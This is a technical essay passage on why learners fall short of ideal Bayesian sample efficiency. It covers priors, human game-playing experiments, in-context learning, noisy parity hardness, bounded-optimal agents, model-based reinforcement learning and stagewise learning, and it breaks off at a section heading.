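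The theorems also allow a single learner to work well in many fields. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that nearly all the data sets in the theorems' uniform average look random. At most one binary string in about 500,000 has a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself. Real data sets, by contrast, are highly compressible, and neural networks favour compressible patterns too. Networks designed for images compressed the labels in tabular data unrelated to images. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probability to number sequences with simple rules, and even untrained language models with random weights had this bias. Rathmanner and Hutter make a similar case for Solomonoff's predictor, which assumes that the environment has some structure without assuming a particular one.

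Arguments from algorithmic simplicity do assume a particular prior, as Wolpert objects, but the assumption is weak enough to cover very different subjects, and the compressibility of real data is evidence for it.

### Human players without familiar cues

People bring a great deal of prior knowledge to a new task. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on it. They built a platform game in which a character has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then changed the game's appearance or controls without changing the shortest route to the goal. For each version, they recruited 120 people online and asked them to finish as quickly as possible, without explaining the goal.

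| Change to the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hide which surfaces are solid | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects look misleading, such as enemies that look like sweets or coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures hide the surfaces, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
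| Objects are plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues about objects are missing | over 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone who played the original game went to the key before the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. The most general assumptions mattered most, namely that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. In the hardest version, players moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. Many others gave up, so the average probably understates the difficulty. The researchers more than doubled the pay to encourage people to continue.

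To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues ran a curiosity-driven learner, a program that rewards itself for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. They used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the solid surfaces made no significant difference, but the program needed about twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute the slowdown to its convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way and so has a built-in assumption about visual similarity. Their averages include only runs in which the program succeeded.

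Visual cues explain only part of the difference between people and the program. On a small game of this type, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million, over 1,300 times as many. Removing the visual cues from the larger game made people only about 11 times slower. However, these players still knew that things fall, that the arrow keys move the character and that a game has a goal. No experiment can remove everything an adult knows, so it remains unclear how fast people would learn without prior knowledge.

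Strong expectations can also reduce reward. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, but further rewards were hidden in empty space. They assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. A player who repeated this strategy of going straight to the princess would never discover the mistake, much as an agent with the dogmatic prior never tests its belief.

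### Building the knowledge in

If prior knowledge explains much of how fast humans learn, a program with similar knowledge should also learn fast. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested this with an agent called EMPA. It assumes from the start that a game has several kinds of object, that each kind moves in a characteristic way, and that contact between two kinds always has the same effects, such as one pushing or destroying the other. It also assumes that the player wins or loses when the number of objects of some kind reaches zero.

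Within this framework, EMPA infers a game's rules by Bayesian inference. With ten kinds of object, more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games are possible. EMPA assigns them equal prior probability, so its prior knowledge consists entirely of what the framework excludes. Identifying one of these games takes about 125 bits of information. EMPA looks for this information by planning contacts between objects that it has not yet seen touch. It then simulates possible moves under the most probable rules and breaks each goal into smaller ones.

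Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. All objects were coloured blocks, so people could not recognise a key or a monster by sight. They measured efficiency by combining the share of levels completed with the number of levels completed per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games. Double DQN, a reinforcement learning program without EMPA's prior knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, whereas Double DQN took 250,000 steps to solve two and had not solved the other three after a million steps.

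Knowledge of objects was not enough. EMPA failed on many games when the researchers replaced its exploration with random exploration or removed parts of its planner. It also had two advantages that an agent in the real world would not have. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see, and the games were written in the same language as its hypotheses, which guaranteed realizability. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work where the framework fits less well.

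In a debate about a LessWrong essay on the difference in sample efficiency between people and neural networks, one commenter argued that EMPA is no evidence about deep learning because it is not a deep learning system. Another replied that EMPA shows that an ordinary learning method can match people once it has informative priors. The reply seems right for these games, but it doesn't establish that a neural network could acquire such priors from a modest amount of data.

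### Slow learning in the weights, fast learning in context

Training adjusts a language model's weights a little at a time over an enormous number of examples. This in effect builds the model's prior, which in-context learning then updates from a few examples. As the LessWrong essay points out, the same architecture can therefore look extremely inefficient when it starts from random weights and very efficient when it adapts from a trained state.

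*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) compares the two ways of learning from the same examples, starting from a trained model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Number of examples | In context | Updating all weights | Updating with LoRA, which trains a small add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 70.4 |
| 16 | 89.3 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
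| 32 | 89.6 | 90.5 | 89.8 |

In-context learning does better when examples are scarce, but it has almost stopped improving by 16 examples. A more restricted weight update reached 77.3% with four examples, so a method that updates weights need not need many more examples than in-context learning if it starts from a good model and changes it only slightly.

Researchers need tasks with a known Bayes-optimal solution to measure how close in-context learning comes to the best possible performance. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) calls the shortfall from that optimum the Bayes gap. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tests, each of 16 symbols stood for a hidden pair of items that followed separate patterns, and the pairing changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayes-optimal predictor still lost 0.038 bits per symbol relative to the informed predictor, while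 eight-layer networks lost 0.040. If losses fall in inverse proportion to sequence length, the networks needed only about 6% more symbols to match the Bayes-optimal predictor.

Networks with two layers and less training lost 0.134 to 0.143 bits. A Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs lost only 0.124 bits, so the smaller networks had apparently made little use of the hidden structure.

A trained network can also fail in the same way as a Bayesian predictor with a wrong prior. Feder and Urbanke trained other networks on sequences with one fixed pairing and then scrambled the symbols. After 1,024 symbols, a network's loss was still 2.31 bits per symbol, against 2.30 for the exact Bayesian predictor with the same wrong prior. In theory, that loss never falls below about 2.24, however long the sequence, because the prior rules out the process that generated the sequence.

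Even with the right prior, a learner that performs slightly worse than the ideal agent can need many more examples to reach high accuracy. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, trained Transformers to predict points on noisy curves of varying complexity. To reach low accuracy targets, the networks needed on average at most 10% more examples than the Bayes-optimal method, but they needed about 45% more to reach the highest target.

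Joo and Klabjan attribute this to an excess error that stops shrinking while each new example provides less information than the last. For illustration, suppose the ideal learner's error after t examples is 1/t and the network's is 1/t + 0.01. To reach an error of 0.1, the ideal learner needs 10 examples and the network needs 12. To reach 0.02, they need 50 and 100. The ideal learner reaches 0.01 after 100 examples, but the network never does. Larger networks and longer training sequences reduced the excess error but did not remove the pattern.

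These were small networks trained on artificial tasks. Nobody knows the exact prior of a large language model, so researchers mostly check whether its stated or implied probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger and more capable models are more consistent with the rule. But *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that language models generally violate it when they update in context, although suitable tools help.

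Models can update too much or too little on evidence. In *BayesBench* (2026), larger models sometimes reacted too strongly to coin tosses and made predictions that were too extreme. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, at first updated its internal estimates by about the right amount in repeated games, but by too little as the games went on. Its estimates moved away from the Bayesian answer as evidence accumulated, whereas those of a learner that was only slow would have moved towards it.

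### Whether evolution explains human speed

People, too, start new tasks with the results of earlier learning. The LessWrong essay argues that a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours is making the last adjustments after nearly two decades of other experience, and that evolution supplied further priors before birth. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel rejects evolution as an explanation in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. By his count, the human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. The weights of leading AI models take up terabytes, so the genome cannot contain anything comparable. Patel thinks it more likely that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which define what the brain learns to do well. The equivalent of training the weights would still happen within each lifetime.

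He is right about storage, but a short prior can replace a large amount of evidence. In the code example, one sentence can state that all answers depend on ten hidden bits. This reduces the number of possible tables from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2¹⁰, so a learner that would otherwise consider every table equally likely needs 1,014 fewer bits of evidence. With twenty hidden bits, an equally short sentence saves more than a million bits. A loss function or reward can also be compact. EMPA's rule of seeking out untested contacts is short, and the agent did far worse without it.

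The LessWrong essay describes a related experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained a language model on 160 million symbols from grid simulations, each with its own randomly chosen rule, before training it on text. The model then learned up to 1.6 times faster than one without this initial training. Training first on the simulations also helped more than training first on ten times as much ordinary web text. A short program can generate such simulations, so a compact source can provide useful prior knowledge.

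For an ideal predictor, however, the benefit of prior knowledge is limited. Solomonoff's predictor gives some weight to every computable prior. If a prior takes L bits to describe, the predictor's total log loss is at most about L bits higher than that of a predictor that starts with that prior. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits at two bits per letter. If it alone specified the human prior, lacking it would add at most about 6 billion bits to an ideal predictor's total loss, which is a tenth of a bit per token over 60 billion tokens. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. So if evolution does explain most of the difference, this is because real learners are far from ideal and need vast amounts of data to discover something that has a fairly short description.

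Evidence from infants does not show whether prior knowledge is inborn or learned early. Dubey and colleagues cite studies in which babies had a basic notion of objects by two months and grouped things by similarity at three to five months, but could recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The abilities that appear earliest also mattered most in the platform game. Evolution could have given infants these abilities directly, or a strong tendency to learn them first.

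Patel's other objection is that evolution cannot explain why AI models need so much data for each new skill even after their initial training. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. But AI companies, he writes, employ at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading criteria, and a model may attempt a single practice task hundreds or thousands of times. According to the LessWrong essay, though, a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, and follow the conventions of a body of code within a session.

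Both descriptions can be accurate. A task that recombines familiar elements already has a high prior weight, so a few examples are enough to identify it. A skill unlike anything in the training data has a low prior weight and may require changing the network's weights. The amount of data companies buy is also a poor measure of the minimum a model needs. Patel himself notes that inefficient training is affordable because its cost is spread over billions of sessions. Companies also want high reliability, and the last improvements in reliability usually take the most examples.

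Byrnes proposes a comparison that allows for prior experience. He argues that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on games, videos and books, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. If one existed, he says, companies would have used it, because it would be much easier than their present methods. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are missing, but thought that such a model might also be too large for a car's computer, and gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means two years at the wheel, it is still almost 600 times the teenager's 30 hours.

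## Limits of computation and memory

Prior knowledge reduces the number of observations a learner needs. But a learner can have enough observations to settle a question and still be unable to answer it, because working out what the observations imply would take too much time or memory.

### A hidden code with false answers

The ten-bit code from the first section becomes a problem of this kind if some of the answers are wrong, say each with probability 1/10, independently of the others. Computer scientists call this learning parity with noise, or noisy parity.

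One contradiction no longer rules out a code. By Bayes' rule, each answer makes the codes that disagree with it nine times less probable relative to the codes that agree. The true code disagrees with about a tenth of the answers and every other code with about half, so the true code soon becomes the most probable.

The true code and any particular wrong code imply the same answer to half of the questions, and those questions don't help to tell them apart. On the other half, the answer favours the true code nine times out of ten. By a standard bound, the chance that a particular wrong code fits at least as well as the true one after m questions is at most 0.8ᵐ. The chance that any of the 1,023 wrong codes does so is at most 1,023 × 0.8ᵐ, which falls below 5% at 45 questions. With truthful answers, 15 questions gave the same confidence.

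The forgetful learner does much worse. It was only slow when all answers were truthful, but it never settles when a few are false, because it drops any code that an answer contradicts. It keeps the true code for only ten questions on average and then needs about 2,046 more to find it again, so in the long run it holds the true code about 0.5% of the time.

Longer codes need only about three more questions per bit. The hard part is finding the code that fits best.

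| Length of the code | Questions that suffice (95% confidence) | Codes to compare | Batches to solve, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 45 | 1,024 | 3 |
| 100 bits | 325 | 10³⁰ | 38,000 |
| 1,000 bits | 3,120 | 10³⁰¹ | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |

In the shortcut shown in the last column, the learner takes a batch of n independent answers from a large stock, solves them as if they were all true, and checks the resulting code against other answers. This works once a batch contains no false answers, and the probability that a given batch has none is 0.9ⁿ. An ordinary computer can solve a 100-bit code this way, but not a 1,000-bit one.

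Solving the equations without looking for a batch without errors fails because elimination adds answers together. The sum of two answers is wrong 18% of the time, the sum of four 30%, and the sum of twenty 49.4%. With 1,000 bits, elimination typically combines hundreds of answers to find each bit, so the result is no better than a coin toss.

The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, from 2003, limits this build-up by using far more data. If two questions include the same positions among the first 125, adding their answers cancels those positions. Seven rounds of such matching reduce a 1,000-bit code to its last 125 bits, and each remaining equation combines only 128 answers. Each equation is right barely more than half the time, but the learner can still recover those bits from enough of them. The learner needs about 3 × 10³⁸ answers to find enough matches. Collecting them at a billion per second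 would take about 10²² years, although 3,120 answers are enough to determine the code.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the algorithm's running time for d bits as 2^(O(d/log d)). This is much faster than comparing all 2ᵈ codes but still much slower than polynomial time, which is bounded by a fixed power of d.

### Whether results from 2026 change the figures

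Research published in August and September 2026 still treats noisy parity as hard. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, recovers a long random code with a fixed probability of success, and derives from this that another learning problem is hard. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) still cites the algorithm from 2003 and notes that a known reduction extends it to cases where an adversary chooses which answers to falsify, as long as the questions remain random.

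Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* that much cryptography depends on the same assumption. Nobody has proved it. Checking whether a proposed code fits most of the answers is easy, so if P equalled NP, finding the code would be easy too. A proof that noisy parity is hard would therefore also settle whether P equals NP.

Learning with errors is a closely related problem in which the equations use arithmetic modulo a large prime and every answer is slightly off. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that distinguishes such equations from random ones using barely more than n of them, in time and memory of order 2^(n/ln ln n), with constants omitted. Having little data therefore doesn't always require an exponential search, but the algorithm still needs far more than polynomial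 time and memory.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Noisy parity is not among the highlights listed in *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), which says that none of the results brings P versus NP closer to an answer. But one result lowers ω, the exponent for multiplying matrices, from about 2.37 to 2.25, which affects a special case of noisy parity. When only k of the n bits are 1 and the noise is heavy, a leading method takes time of about (n/k)^(ωk/3). For ten 1s among 1,000 bits, the lower ω reduces this estimate from about 6 × 10¹⁵ steps to 10¹⁵, ignoring constant factors, which are often enormous in fast matrix multiplication.

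Later that month, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption that solving certain logical puzzles with n variables takes time exponential in n. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the best version of the new algorithm does not beat exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. A theoretical gap between what data determine and what programs can extract may therefore close without changing what real learners can do.

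### Gradient descent on parities

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the average error on a batch of examples. Gradient descent fails to learn long parities even when every example is labeled correctly.

The reason is that averages contain almost no information about which code is correct. If "odd" is written as −1 and "even" as +1, the answers of any two different codes have zero correlation, because they agree on exactly half of all questions. If a quantity depends only on the question and has an average square of at most 1, its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ codes add up to at most 1, by a theorem from Fourier analysis. The average squared correlation over the codes is therefore at most 1/2ⁿ.

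Each component of the gradient depends on the answers only through such correlations. For a typical ten-bit code, the informative part of the gradient has a relative size of about 1/32. For a 100-bit code it is about 10⁻¹⁵, and detecting it in an average would take around 10³⁰ examples, while elimination needs about 102. The network's weights therefore move in almost the same way during training whatever the code is.

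Statistical query algorithms receive only averages over all possible examples, each accurate to within a small error called the tolerance. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance to learn arbitrary parities. Elimination avoids this limit because it uses individual answers. Gradient descent on very small batches also uses individual answers, so the limit doesn't strictly apply to it. A network designed for the purpose could in principle exploit those answers, but that is no reason to expect an ordinary network to discover elimination.

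Codes with few 1s are easier for gradient descent to learn. Only 161,700 codes of 100 bits have exactly three 1s, and ordinary networks can learn such codes.

Networks can also do well when the code is short and the noise is extreme. Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023) designed two-layer networks that beat classical algorithms in this range. In one comparison, the code has 26 bits and the answers are wrong 49.8% of the time. Each answer carries only about 0.00001 bits of information, so even an ideal learner needs over two million of them. The shortcut of solving batches took 3.12 days on 64 processor cores. These successes don't contradict the theorem, because there are only 67 million 26-bit codes, few enough for a computer to try them all.

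### Weak and strong feasibility

Kosoy distinguishes two levels of computational feasibility. An algorithm is weakly feasible if its computing time is at most polynomial in the number of hypotheses, or exponential in the description length of the correct hypothesis. These two bounds are roughly equivalent, because the number of possible descriptions doubles with each additional bit. An algorithm is strongly feasible if it takes polynomial time even for the full hypothesis space, without going through the hypotheses one by one.

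Comparing every code with the noisy answers is weakly feasible for codes of any length. Elimination is strongly feasible when the answers are truthful, but nobody knows a strongly feasible method for noisy answers. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is weakly feasible when the list of environments is short. According to Kosoy, theorists know how to prove performance guarantees for strongly feasible algorithms only in narrow cases, such as reinforcement learning with few states.

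Kosoy points out that exact Bayes-optimal planning is intractable even for a handful of hypotheses, each a small Markov decision process. If there are no traps, posterior sampling approaches Bayes-optimal performance as the discount factor approaches 1. Kosoy suspects that no feasible method does so in general, but has no proof.

Deep learning does not fit neatly into either level. Finding the exact network that fits a set of data is NP-complete in general, meaning it is as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast solution. Yet training often works. Kosoy sees explaining why training succeeds on practical problems despite this barrier as a key challenge for theory. She tentatively suggests that it succeeds because the world has structure at separate scales of space and time, which networks for images already exploit. A parity has no such structure, since changing any relevant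 bit reverses the answer. Noisy parity shows that the barrier is probably real for some learning problems, but it does not show how common such problems are outside cryptography.

### The best program for a given machine

If no feasible program could have done better, it seems odd to call a learner inefficient for falling short of the Bayes-optimal agent. Russell and Subramanian proposed another standard in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and class of environments if no other program that the machine can run earns a higher expected score. In symbols,

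l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that can run on M

where M is the machine, E is the class of environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected score of machine and program together. The score includes the consequences of thinking for too long. For example, a program that finds the perfect chess move after its time has run out loses the game.

With this standard, a learner's shortfall has three parts:

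informed − learner = (informed − Bayes-optimal) + (Bayes-optimal − bounded-optimal) + (bounded-optimal − learner)

These parts are due to ignorance, limited computation and avoidable inefficiency. None of them can be negative on average if the same prior applies throughout and the learner runs on the machine in question.

Suppose a learner has seen 10,000 noisy answers about a 1,000-bit code and now earns a point for each new question whose true answer it predicts. The informed agent and the Bayes-optimal agent both earn practically one point per question, while a learner that tosses a coin averages half a point. If noisy parity is as hard as cryptographers assume, no program on a real computer does noticeably better than the coin tosser, so its entire half-point shortfall is due to limited computation. If the answers had all been true, a laptop could have found the code by Gaussian elimination,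 and the same coin tossing would lose the same half point through avoidable inefficiency.

Bounded-optimal behaviour can also differ in kind from ideal behaviour. After those 10,000 answers, the Bayes-optimal agent would bet a large sum on its next prediction, while a bounded-optimal program should refuse the bet.

The main weakness of this standard is that we rarely know the bounded-optimal program. In the example, the size of the second part rests on an unproved assumption, and discovering a fast algorithm would move the loss from the second part to the third. Russell and Subramanian also propose a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, once the environments are complex enough, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine. The factor must not grow with the complexity of the environments.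 The looser standard makes proofs easier, as ignoring constant factors does elsewhere in computer science, but a factor of a thousand can make a large difference to the cost of the hardware.

### Agents with few internal states

Too little memory limits an agent's performance no matter how much time it has. For example, a robot might alternate between two junctions that look identical, whichever way it turns. It earns a point each time it goes left at the first or right at the second. If it knows only that it is at a junction, it can earn at most half a point per step on average, however long it practises. With one bit of memory to track which junction comes next, it can earn a point every time.

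Real agents face the same problem on a much larger scale. Kosoy observes that an agent's hypotheses must be simpler to compute than the agent, while the universe that contains the agent is more complex. Realizability, which many of the earlier guarantees require, therefore fails.

In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) proved what such an agent can still achieve. Their agent interacts with an arbitrary environment in one unbroken run. It reduces its history to one of S internal states, which a fixed rule updates after each observation. For each state and action, it stores an estimate of future reward and a count of how often it has tried that action in that state. It always takes the action with the highest estimate. As in UCBVI, the estimates include a bonus for rarely tried actions, which makes the agent explore. The agent plans further ahead as it gains experience.

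The guarantee depends on a quantity called distortion. The agent can't distinguish between two histories that lead to the same internal state, but the best future reward achievable after taking the same action may differ between them. Distortion is the largest such difference over all planning horizons beyond a certain length. In the junction example it is 1, because going left earns a point at one junction and nothing at the other, and the future is the same either way.

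Dong and colleagues show that the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best possible policy, eventually falls to at most four times the distortion. The time this takes is polynomial in the size of the agent's table and the time needed to evaluate the best policy the agent can represent. It does not depend on the complexity of the environment or on the time needed to evaluate the best possible policy, which may be infinite.

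The permanent loss is partly unavoidable. In some environments, even the best policy based on the internal states loses at least the distortion on every step, so no learning method that uses only those states can do better. The new agent's limit is four times the distortion, and a better algorithm might bring it closer to this minimum. Some standard methods do much worse even if they know the environment's rules, because their loss can be the distortion multiplied by the evaluation time. With a distortion of 0.01 and an evaluation time of 50 steps, they can lose about 0.5 points per step, compared with a limit of 0.04 for the new agent.

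A polynomial bound can still allow very slow learning. With zero distortion, the main term in the bound on regret after T steps is (√(SA) + τ) × T^(4/5), where S is the number of agent states, A is the number of actions and τ is the evaluation time. If the agent has 50 states and 2 actions and τ is 10, then ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret per step falls to 0.1 only after about 320 billion steps. Halving it takes 32 times as many steps.

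A simulated service station illustrates the agent. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service always takes one step and costs the station $0.50, while slow service costs it nothing but has only an even chance of finishing at each step. Customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen had to wait long. The best policy is to serve everyone fast, which earns $0.50 per step. The agent's internal state records only whether a customer is present, not the station's reputation, yet the agent gradually learns that fast service brings in more customers.

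Two simpler agents never do. One estimates the arrival rate without experimenting. The other tries a little fast service to see whether profit rises, but twelve quick services in a row are very unlikely unless the agent chooses fast service nearly every time. The chance is 1 in 4,096 with slow service alone, and still only about 1 in 1,300 with fast service on 10% of steps. The agent therefore sees the cost of fast service but hardly any of the benefit. More time would not help this agent either, though its problem is how it explores, not its memory.

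An inefficient learner can therefore eventually perform as well as its memory allows and still never match the informed agent. In the junction example, no amount of experience makes up for the missing bit.

### Using computation to save data

The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm uses extra data to save computation. A learning agent can also use extra computation to save data, which is often more useful when real experience is slow or expensive to collect.

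Suppose, for example, that the forgetful learner of the noise-free code writes every question and answer in a notebook and tests each random guess against the notebook before asking anything new. Once the notebook contains enough answers to determine the code, which takes 11.6 questions on average, the learner can find the code without asking any more. It still makes about 1,023 wrong guesses and checks about two entries for each, so the total number of comparisons remains around 2,000. The notes take up about 130 bits and reduce the number of questions from 2,046 to 11.6.

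A Bayes-optimal learner would gain nothing from revisiting old data, because it uses all the information in each observation the first time. If a learner does improve by revisiting old data, that is a sign that it missed something earlier.

Reinforcement learning programs use the same principle when they store past experience and train on it repeatedly. Model-based programs go further by learning a model of the environment, which they use to plan or to practise on imagined experience. A common test gives a program about two hours of real-time play on each of 26 Atari games. Scores are scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score. A version of DQN tuned to reuse its data reached an average of about 0.25, and a data-saving version of MuZero, which plans with a learned model, reached about 0.5.

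EfficientZero, a 2021 program based on MuZero, reached a mean human-normalized score of about 1.9. MuZero had trained its model only through rewards and the quantities derived from them, and rewards are often sparse. EfficientZero also trained the model to predict its own internal representation of the next screen, so it could learn from every step, even those without a reward. This took a lot of computation. Training on two hours of play took about seven hours on four graphics processors, and the program had to start from scratch for each game.

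Its successor, EfficientZero V2, averaged 2.43 but beat the human scores on only 15 of the 26 games. A few very high scores can greatly raise such an average. If the program averaged 0.5 on the 11 games it lost, it must have averaged about 3.8 on the others. The set of 26 also leaves out *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete a long sequence of moves before receiving any reward. Replaying old experience does not help much in that game because the experience contains no example of success.

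Dreamer 4, from 2025, avoided the need to explore by learning from recordings. It obtained diamonds in the game *Minecraft*, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the game during training. The program learned a model of the game from recorded human play and then practised inside the model. It reached diamonds in under 1% of its attempts, so the method can work but isn't reliable. Dreamer 4 shows that a program can improve on recorded behaviour by practising inside a learned model. But the recordings included people who already knew where to find diamonds and which tools they require, so the result doesn't show that a program could discover how to obtain them with equally little experience of its own.

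The simplest way to reduce the amount of data a language model needs is to train it on the same text more than once. In experiments, up to about four passes helped almost as much as the same quantity of new text, and further passes helped less and less. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a method from 2025, finds pairs of related documents in the training data and trains a model to write one when given the other. The model then generates a large amount of new text, which developers add to the original data. This gave a substantial part of the improvement that twenty times as much distinct text would have given. The generated text adds practice with connections between documents, which ordinary training had largely missed because it treats each document separately. It adds no facts about the world beyond those stated or implied in the original documents.

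Whether it is worth using more computation to save real trials depends on how much time and money each requires. Running a computer program to see whether it works often takes less computation, and is more accurate, than having a large network predict the result. AI companies have concentrated much of their reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind, where they have little reason to save real trials. Saving trials matters more when they wear out a robot or, as in medicine, take years.

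### Whether imagined experience counts

Byrnes objects to sample counts that leave out imagined and replayed experience. His example is AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go through about 40 million games against itself. Suppose someone showed that it needed only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head". Byrnes would find that interesting, but would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how the system learns.

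Byrnes adds that a person who replays a memory or plays chess in their head is mostly not paying attention to anything else. Mental practice therefore takes up time the person could spend on new experience, whereas a program can fit years of practice between two real steps. He accepts that replay matters to anyone with plenty of computing power and little data, but considers it somewhat off-topic in a comparison of human and machine learning. Another participant in the discussion suggested that people might run most of their simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which would make the two cases more alike. Byrnes did not find this plausible.

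The number of real questions matters to someone who has to pay for each one, but the number of comparisons shows whether a learner's way of searching has improved. The notebook did not improve it. For a twenty-bit code, the forgetful learner would still have to make about two million comparisons.

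## What a learner does before it has seen enough data

The forgetful learner in the ten-bit example guesses at random until it finds the right code, so its errors have no pattern. But a partly trained program can also follow a simpler policy consistently and switch to a better one only after much more training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of when this should happen and an experiment in which it does. In the experiment, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, but for a long stretch of its training it runs to the top-left corner of its enclosure, wherever the cheese is.

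### A posterior over policies

The Bayes-optimal agent assigns probabilities to environments and works out from them what to do. Elliott and colleagues instead assign probabilities to settings of a neural network's weights, each of which defines a policy. Bayes' rule can't update these probabilities in the usual way, because a policy makes no predictions that the data could contradict. Reward therefore takes the place of evidence. After n episodes, the probability of a weight setting w is proportional to

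(prior probability of w) × e^(−n·Gₙ(w))

Here Gₙ(w) estimates the policy's regret G(w), which in this theory means how much less reward per episode a fixed policy earns, on average, than the best available policy. Elliott and colleagues call the result a generalised posterior.

The episodes may come from other policies, such as the network's earlier ones. To correct for this, the estimate gives double weight to an episode that w would produce twice as often as the policy that produced it. Calculating these weights requires only the action probabilities, because the environment's probabilities cancel out.

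Many weight settings produce nearly the same policy, so a policy's total probability depends on both its regret and the number of such settings.

### The trade-off between regret and complexity

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how precisely the weights have to be set. The weight settings around a given solution whose regret exceeds the solution's by less than a small amount ε form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Making ε ten times smaller makes the region 100 times smaller if λ is 2, and 10 billion times smaller if λ is 10.

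In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) explain that a direction in weight space adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient if the loss rises with the square of the distance moved, 1/4 if it rises with the fourth power, and nothing if the weights can move without changing the loss. The coefficient measures a policy's effective complexity, which may be far lower than the number of weights suggests.

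After n episodes, the factor e^(−nG) hardly penalises extra regret below about 1/n. The region that matters around a solution therefore has a volume of about 1/n^λ, and its total posterior weight is about e^(−nG)/n^λ. The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy:

F = nG + λ ln n

The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The regret term in the free energy grows faster than the other term, so regret matters more as data accumulate.

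Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.05 and a coefficient of 2, while an optimal policy has no regret and a coefficient of 10.

| Episodes | Free energy, simple policy | Free energy, optimal policy | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 37.4 | 62.1 | 50 billion to 1 for the simple policy |
| 1,050 | 66.4 | 69.6 | 23 to 1 for the simple policy |
| 1,124 | 70.2 | 70.2 | even |
| 1,200 | 74.2 | 70.9 | 27 to 1 for the optimal policy |
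| 2,000 | 115.2 | 76.0 | 10¹⁷ to 1 for the optimal policy |

The switch happens when n/ln n equals the difference in coefficients divided by the difference in regret, here 8/0.05 = 160. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy.

The simple policy stays ahead for longer when its regret is smaller. With a regret of 0.005, it would stay ahead until about 15,400 episodes. These figures are approximate because the formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior. They also depend on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten would move the switch in the example from 1,124 episodes to about 67.

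### A mouse that runs to the corner

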